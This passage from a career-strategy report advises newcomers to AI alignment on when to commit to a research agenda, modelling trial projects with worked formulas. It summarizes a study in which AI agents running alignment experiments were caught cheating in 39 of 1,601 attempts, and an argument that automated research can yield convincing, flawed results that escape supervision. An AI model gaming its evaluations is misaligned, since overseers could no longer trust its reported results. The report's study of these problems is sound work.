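Differences in how sources define the field affect the totals even more than counting errors do. The largest agenda in Arb Research's review has over 500 full-time workers, which would be most of the technical total here, so the two sources must define the field differently. In his introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Wiblin writes that the main branch of interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, while the table lists 122 full-time workers.

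Even if the total were twice as large, the field would be much smaller than those in the career studies. Jia and colleagues' sample alone included 14,715 physicists. In a small field, a topic may have only one main employer. Redwood Research accounts for ten of the 11 people listed under AI control, and MIRI's ten made up more than half of those listed under agent foundations before its team left. The count misses people who work on these topics inside larger organizations, but a researcher in a small agenda will probably find it harder to leave a bad employer without also leaving the topic. Neal's advice to settle on a line of work before looking for the right employer depends on that line of work having several employers.

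The field is also too young for some kinds of evidence. The analysis estimates that the number of technical workers grows by 21% a year. At that rate it doubles every 3.6 years, so at least half of today's workers arrived within that time. Lin and colleagues compared generalists with specialists over careers of at least 40 years. MIRI turned to alignment only around 2003, so nobody can yet check whether Lin and colleagues' result holds for whole careers in alignment.

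A headcount also cannot measure how often researchers change agendas, because the total would stay the same if ten people left interpretability and ten others joined it. Measuring this would require a study that followed individuals and recorded both their topics and their employers.

### How long the work can pay off

In most sciences, a young researcher can expect her field to need people like her for decades. Many alignment researchers doubt this about their own field because they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Some expect AGI to be followed by superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability.

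Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ a lot even within one organization. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers, using a definition of AGI from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median forecast was nine years, or 2032, and the mean was 14.6 years. Most expected AGI in under ten years, but one expected it in 52. The poll is three years old, and it is a poor guide to expert opinion in general because people who think AGI is close have more reason to work at MIRI.

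A forecast of when AGI will arrive isn't enough to predict when a researcher's work will stop being useful, because that also depends on her topic. Her skills could become obsolete before AGI arrives if AI systems take over her part of the research, or remain valuable afterward if people still need to check what those systems do.

Researchers have responded differently to the possibility of a short horizon. Google DeepMind wants its interpretability work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that is useful within two to five, because it considers an early arrival of AGI the most important case to influence. MIRI doubts that technical research will succeed in time unless governments slow AI development, so it prioritized policy. Gillen agrees that most safety research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he also ranks efforts to delay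 it above technical work. But he has continued to do slow theoretical research, which could still matter if there is more time.

The DeepMind team wants quick results partly because of its short horizon, but it also argues that researchers make faster progress when they can test their ideas early, and that this would be true even if AGI were 20 years away. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that such planning steers people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their work would change the world. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. The commenters disagree about how science advances, so a better forecast of AGI would not settle their argument.

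Trying a new topic can be worthwhile when the horizon is uncertain, even if it would not be with a horizon known to be short. In the worked example of a student trying a new topic, the average gain is −0.36 units with three years left and 7.74 with thirty, if going back loses her one unit. If the two horizons were equally likely, the average gain would be 3.69. This assumes that a year of useful work is worth the same in both. Someone who shares the DeepMind team's priorities would give more weight to the short horizon, and the trial would no longer be worthwhile if she thought her work mattered 22 times as much there.

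### What a trial costs

AI systems can now run some alignment experiments for much less than a person would charge. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned teams of five AI agents to reduce each of ten specific faults in a small language model, such as deception or a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes.

The agents, which ran on the model Claude Opus 4.8, began with a shared survey of earlier research. Each then proposed a method, wrote the code, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. Each agent could read the others' results before trying again, and a team could continue for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had not been trying to improve, without much loss of general ability.

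Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. These figures exclude the cost of the computers used for training and of the other AI systems that surveyed the literature and checked the agents' work.

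Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a fair contest. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so benefited from luck. The researchers may also not have been the strongest in the field. But in another comparison, the agents could test and revise human proposals, starting from a researcher's idea in 30 runs and choosing their own direction in 30 others. The two sets of runs did about equally well, so experience with these topics did not provide a better starting point.

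The agents explored little on their own. Of their methods for addressing the fault of agreeing with users, 98% belonged to one family, which was already prominent in the literature. Teams that tried a wider range of ideas did not score higher. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another AI system rated as novel, results in longer simulated conversations were much better for one fault and worse for another. Making ideas easy to test therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will try very different approaches.

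A newcomer also learns little about match quality when agents test a method for her. She may learn by the next day whether it works, but not whether she is good at the research or enjoys it. None of the 28 researchers in the experiment were newcomers, since all had at least a year's experience in technical safety and had written a paper on one of the faults. Chen and colleagues did not measure how long someone needs to get started on an unfamiliar topic, with or without AI assistance, so their hourly costs are not estimates of the cost of entering one.

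Google DeepMind's practice gives a better idea of how long people need. Its interpretability team aims to limit an open-ended exploration to two weeks before looking for a concrete task that can test the findings. That is shorter than one of Emory's laboratory rotations, but the target is for experienced researchers who already have the tools.

A trial also has to measure the right thing. The DeepMind team says it learned little about how promising sparse autoencoders were in the first six months after an influential Anthropic paper on them. Much of the work made autoencoders reproduce a model's activity more accurately, but nobody knew how accurate they had to be. The team learned far more by testing them on practical tasks.

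Much alignment research has no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that many alignment tasks are hard to supervise, so automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Chen and colleagues could check their agents' methods against benchmarks, and they still caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In agent foundations, where researchers are trying to develop new theory, a mistake could be much harder to detect. Gillen's team joined Resolution partly to find out whether AI can speed up this work, and he says it's unclear how much it will help.

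## Should a newcomer to alignment commit early to one agenda?

For most newcomers, the best plan is probably to run a few short projects, commit to the agenda whose project went best, and set a date for reconsidering. Nobody has compared newcomers who followed different plans, so this recommendation is based on advice from people in the field and on a formula whose inputs are mostly guesses. Some newcomers will still have good reasons to commit at once or to survey the field first.

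### The case for committing at once

A newcomer who commits at once starts building skill immediately and avoids changes of topic, which usually lower a paper's impact. She doesn't need years of preparation first. According to *AGI safety career advice*, first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to begin deep-learning research, although coding skill matters much more. She can also learn many of the ideas behind alignment on the job, especially in an engineering-heavy role.

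A newcomer to alignment may not have long to explore. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours asked readers to consider aiming for work that would have an impact sooner, whatever cause they work on. If a newcomer has only three years, a year of exploring uses a third of that time.

Early entrants to a small field can also become senior quickly. Neel Nanda was leading Google DeepMind's interpretability team at 26, after about four years in the area. He told 80,000 Hours that people who join a fast-growing field can become some of its most experienced members "extremely fast," for reasons that have little to do with ability. If technical AI safety keeps growing at its recent rate and few people leave, someone who joins today will be more senior than half of her colleagues in under four years.

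Nanda attributes most of his success to luck, and he joined an agenda that was about to grow. People who committed just as early to an agenda that then shrank are less likely to be interviewed about it. A newcomer who changed agendas would also keep some of her seniority in the field, so his example is a better argument for entering alignment soon than for staying with the first agenda she finds.

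### The case for surveying first

Issawiki's *There is pressure to rush into a technical agenda* argues that probably only one technical agenda will be useful. For example, if MIRI is right about the problem, the researcher Paul Christiano's work is probably useless, and vice versa. Newcomers still feel pressure to choose quickly, because everyone around them is already working on an agenda and technical work has more prestige. The page therefore considers it reasonable to spend about two years on strategic questions before choosing.

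The post *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* suggests, based on conversations with about 75 people on AI safety and governance fellowships, that a large fraction of fellows could not explain from first principles why AI is dangerous. It also describes how people come to skip working this out. Fellowships last 8–12 weeks and usually pair each fellow with a mentor who has an agenda. Fellows need a paper or report to help them get a job, and they are embarrassed to admit that they are confused.

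According to the post, a chemist can do useful work without knowing why chemistry matters, because her field has settled methods. Alignment researchers disagree about basic questions and get little feedback, so those who can't say why alignment is hard can't tell whether their projects matter. The post is more tentative about how far this applies to technical researchers, since most of the fellows worked on governance.

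A newcomer may also find it hard to leave her first agenda. In Bridet and Leighton's simulation, students who had to specialize early were more likely to remain in the wrong field. But nobody has shown that scientists get stuck in their first research topic in the same way.

Surveying agendas before choosing one also has risks. Nanda recalls in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* that the pressure to work out his own position gave him "paralysing uncertainty" and nearly drove him out of the field. In *Concrete advice for forming inside views on AI safety*, he writes that he knows people who do great safety work without such a position, though he thinks good research is hard without a detailed idea of why it matters. *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* concedes that many researchers develop their best intuitions by doing research, and recommends more balance rather than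 an end to the pressure to produce papers.

### The case for short projects and a review date

The third plan resembles the advice in Nanda's *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025). He recommends spending at most one month full-time on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, the newcomer should work in sprints of one or two weeks, and after each sprint drop the project unless it looks truly promising. With two two-week sprints, this schedule would take about three months.

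Nanda's advice is about choosing projects within one agenda, but he gave a similar answer when a reader asked how long to spend choosing between agendas. He suggested trying some of the basics, perhaps through a weekend project, because he expects that to tell people more than a lot of reading would about whether they want to do the work. He also encourages people who care about safety to look beyond interpretability, and thinks AI control and scalable oversight are neglected by comparison.

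Setting a review date helps because beginners often become convinced of a direction before they can recognize a bad one. As March pointed out, a newcomer also gets better at whatever she is doing, which makes the alternatives look worse. Nanda thinks that pushing people to leave failing directions is one of the most valuable things he does as a mentor, so a newcomer might ask someone else to hold her to the date.

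The plan's main weakness is that three months may be too short. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a researcher can find out within hours whether her code works, but may need weeks or months to learn whether a direction was good. He also acknowledges that he selects a certain kind of person to supervise, so his schedule may suit others less well.

### Testing the plans

The worked example of a student trying a new topic also fits a newcomer to alignment. The known topic, which yields 1 unit a year, is the agenda she could join now. The new topic, which has a 30% chance of yielding 2 and otherwise yields 0.2, is another agenda she might try first. With a trial of *t* years, a horizon of *T* years and a switching cost of *c*,

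gain from trying = 0.3*T* − 0.56*t* − 0.7*c*

With a one-year trial and a switching cost of 1, the last two terms come to 1.26. She loses 0.66 units on average over two years (0.6 − 1.26) and gains 0.24 over five (1.5 − 1.26). Someone who expects to have only two years should therefore reject a trial this long.

A three-month trial is much easier to justify. If going back after three months sets her back only 0.25 units, the last two terms come to 0.315 (0.14 + 0.175), and she breaks even at about one year (0.315/0.3).

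This assumes that three months are enough to show whether the agenda is good. Suppose instead that the trial misleads her a quarter of the time, whichever kind of agenda it is, and that she learns nothing more afterwards. She then has

- a 22.5% chance of staying in a good agenda (0.3 × 0.75)
- a 17.5% chance of staying in a bad one (0.7 × 0.25)
- a 60% chance of going back, including a 7.5% chance of leaving an agenda that was good.

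Her gain is now

0.74*t* + 0.225 × 2(*T* − *t*) + 0.175 × 0.2(*T* − *t*) + 0.6 × [(*T* − *t*) − *c*] − *T* = 0.085*T* − 0.345*t* − 0.6*c*

The last two terms come to 0.236, so she breaks even only after about 2.8 years (0.236/0.085). If the trial's result were wrong more than about 35% of the time, the trial would not be worth running, however long her horizon.

A review date recovers some of the loss. Suppose that a year after she started, she finds out whether the agenda she stayed in is good. Suppose also that leaving at that point sets her back a full unit. If the agenda is bad, she gains 0.8 a year by leaving, so the review adds 0.175 × [0.8(*T* − 1) − 1] whenever enough time remains to make leaving worthwhile. The table shows her average gain under each plan.

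| Horizon | One-year trial, never misleads | Three-month trial, never misleads | Three-month trial, misleads a quarter of the time | Same, with a review after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | −0.66 | 0.29 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 1.19 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 10 years | 1.74 | 2.69 | 0.61 | 1.70 |

Over a five-year horizon, the review triples the gain from the unreliable trial. Over horizons longer than about ten years, a full year's trial is better if it really is reliable, because the short trial makes her permanently abandon some good agendas.

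She can choose the length of the trial, but the other inputs are guesses. Nobody has measured how much more a newcomer achieves on a good agenda, how often a short project misleads her, or what she loses by going back. DeepMind's team reports that skills transfer well between safety topics, which suggests that she would lose little by switching, but Demski spent months looking for funding without changing topic. The chance of finding a better agenda matters too. If it were 10% instead of 30%, she would need about four years to break even on the perfectly reliable three-month trial, and the unreliable one would never be worthwhile without a later review. She should therefore try only agendas that she thinks have a reasonable chance of beating the one she could join now.

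A similar calculation applies to the two-year survey. Suppose five agendas look equally promising, only one will prove useful, and a newcomer achieves nothing on the others. If she picks one at random, she has a 20% chance of spending all her time on the useful one. If she surveys them for two years first, the survey has to raise that chance to 60% to break even over three years, 33% over five, and 25% over ten. Researchers who have studied these questions for many years still disagree, so 60% seems unrealistic for a newcomer, but 25% does not. A two-month survey would only have to raise her chance to just over 21%, even over three years. The argument for surveying is therefore much stronger for a couple of months than for a couple of years.

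### Fit and soundness

A newcomer doesn't know whether an agenda suits her or whether it is sound, meaning that its assumptions are true and success would actually make AI safer. A short project is a good test of fit. After a few weeks of probing a model's internals, she will have some idea of whether she is good at it and enjoys it. But even if she does the work well, enjoys it and publishes it, the agenda could still rest on a mistake about how dangerous AI systems will behave. Nanda made this distinction in his reply to the reader, writing that trying things out is less helpful if the newcomer mainly wants to think through how an agenda is supposed to reduce risk.

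Whether a trial is worth running depends on whether the newcomer doubts her fit with the agenda or the agenda's soundness. Suppose an agenda yields 2 if it fits her and is sound, and 0.2 otherwise. Both agendas in this table have a 30% chance of yielding 2.

| | Chance that it fits her | Chance that it is sound | Expected yield once she knows it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda A | 50% | 60% | 1.28 |
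| Agenda B | 75% | 40% | 0.92 |

If a project reveals only fit, she should try A, because she will stay if it fits her. She gains nothing by trying B, because even if it suits her perfectly, its expected yield is still below the 1 unit she could get from the agenda she already knows. Good evidence that B is sound would be more useful, since it would raise B's expected yield to 1.55 before she had tried it.

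She can get some of that evidence by reading and writing. *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* suggests writing an argument for why AI is dangerous without consulting references, then investigating the points where the writer gets stuck. It also recommends reading one experienced researcher closely, perhaps for five hours a week, until the reader can predict what that researcher would say about a new question. A newcomer could do the same with an agenda by listing what has to be true for it to work and asking who disagrees. For people already doing research, *So you want to work on technical AI safety* offers a simpler check, which is whether they can explain how today's experiment helps the project and how the project helps the agenda. If they can't, they may be making no progress.

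Experiments can settle some doubts about whether an agenda is sound. DeepMind's team learned a lot about sparse autoencoders by comparing them with a simple probe on a practical task. So a newcomer might choose a first project that tests whether an agenda's tools beat a simpler alternative, although no such test can show whether future AI systems will try to deceive people.

She should also read recent work, because interpretability has had many fads. Nanda says some lines of research were popular for about a year before running into their limits, and that newcomers who learn from the older literature often join them too late. His examples include incremental improvements to sparse autoencoders, some of which he worked on himself.

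### If the aim is to reduce risk

Most of the evidence on changing topics is based on citations. The pivot penalty matters less to a newcomer who cares more about reducing risk from AI than about being cited. Some of the penalty seems to reflect readership, and a little-cited paper can still solve a problem that an AI company has. She can't ignore the penalty, though. Papers on new topics may be less influential because the researcher is unfamiliar with the topic, and that unfamiliarity would also make them less useful.

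An agenda's soundness becomes more important, because a researcher can build a good record on one that does nothing to make AI safer. Her employers may not notice, since a paper is easier to judge than an improved understanding of the problem. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* warns that people who want to help with them will probably have to make some sacrifices, and urges them to keep a way out wherever they can. tsvibt, who wrote it after about a decade of work on the problem, says the advice isn't a consensus view and comes without evidence.

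In *How to succeed as an early-stage researcher*, an AI governance researcher nearing the end of a doctorate argues instead that newcomers should produce work the community wants and respond to feedback from people they respect, because early in a career "you don't know what's impactful." This is sensible when those people can judge an agenda better than a beginner can. But most people who work on an agenda have already decided that it is sound, so a beginner should also ask people who don't work on it.

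She can also ask the people who would have to use her results. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that researchers outside a company need to convince its safety team that a technique is worth developing, and that they should consider how complex and expensive it is, what side effects it has, and how many people would have to approve it. He recommends contacting junior team members, who have more time. A few conversations might rule out an agenda in a week.

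### A student, an engineer and someone short of money

Benjamin Todd, who cofounded 80,000 Hours, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in 2026 that not everyone needs to plan for the shortest timeline. His scenarios range from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and he says a new graduate and a senior official have very different influence now. A student who could do little before 2029 therefore has more reason to prepare for the longer scenarios, in which exploring is more valuable.

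She can also explore without a long commitment through rotations, fellowships and weekend projects. A fellowship lasts about as long as the three-month trial, but it mostly tests her fit with the mentor's agenda. Nanda thinks a doctorate can be a good place to learn to set new agendas, because students often have more freedom than employees. He advises students to leave early if they get a better research job. He persuaded one student, Josh Engels, to leave early and join his team, and admits he is biased.

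A mid-career engineer may not have to choose an agenda. Nanda says fast, competent engineers can do a lot of good by speeding up a safety team's research, even if they know little about research or machine learning. DeepMind has a small team that does this. Skill in building research tools is useful for many agendas, so she can commit to the role and learn about the agendas from inside. She would give up more pay than a student by leaving her job to explore, so it makes sense to try a project in her spare time first.

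For someone short of money, the horizon may be the date when her savings run out. If she needs something to show within nine months, even the perfectly accurate three-month trial loses her 0.09 units on average. She could keep her job and spread Nanda's month of basics, about 200 hours of work, over 20 weeks at ten hours a week. Funders also offer grants to people moving into the field. *My suggestions on beginner steps in AI alignment* is by a data scientist who quit their job only after getting a grant to work out how to contribute. A grant like that pays for the trial, so she can drop an agenda without having spent her savings on it.

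### When there is a job offer

A job offer makes the known agenda more valuable by adding a salary, colleagues and often a good mentor. Suppose it raises that agenda's yield from 1 to 1.5 units a year. The three-month trial that never misleads then breaks even at about 2.7 years instead of one. The trial that misleads her a quarter of the time is never worthwhile if she learns nothing more later, because even after a promising result, the new agenda's expected yield is only 1.21, which is less than 1.5. The case for accepting the offer is even stronger if she would lose it by waiting.

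A newcomer who is offered a good job on an alignment agenda should accept it for the agenda's sake only if she thinks the agenda is sound, because work on an unsound agenda does little to reduce risk from AI. She might also accept it for a year or two to learn skills she can use elsewhere.

Before accepting a position, a newcomer should find out how easily she could change direction. Nanda says some teams restrict people to a very specific agenda, while others give them more freedom. The team may also change agendas, as Nanda's did when it moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. He recommends asking current students or team members, in private, how much time the supervisor gives them and what they would change. He advises against joining a supervisor with a great reputation if the students say bad things. She could also ask the employer whether people who doubted the agenda were able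 to move to other work, and set her own review date before her first day.
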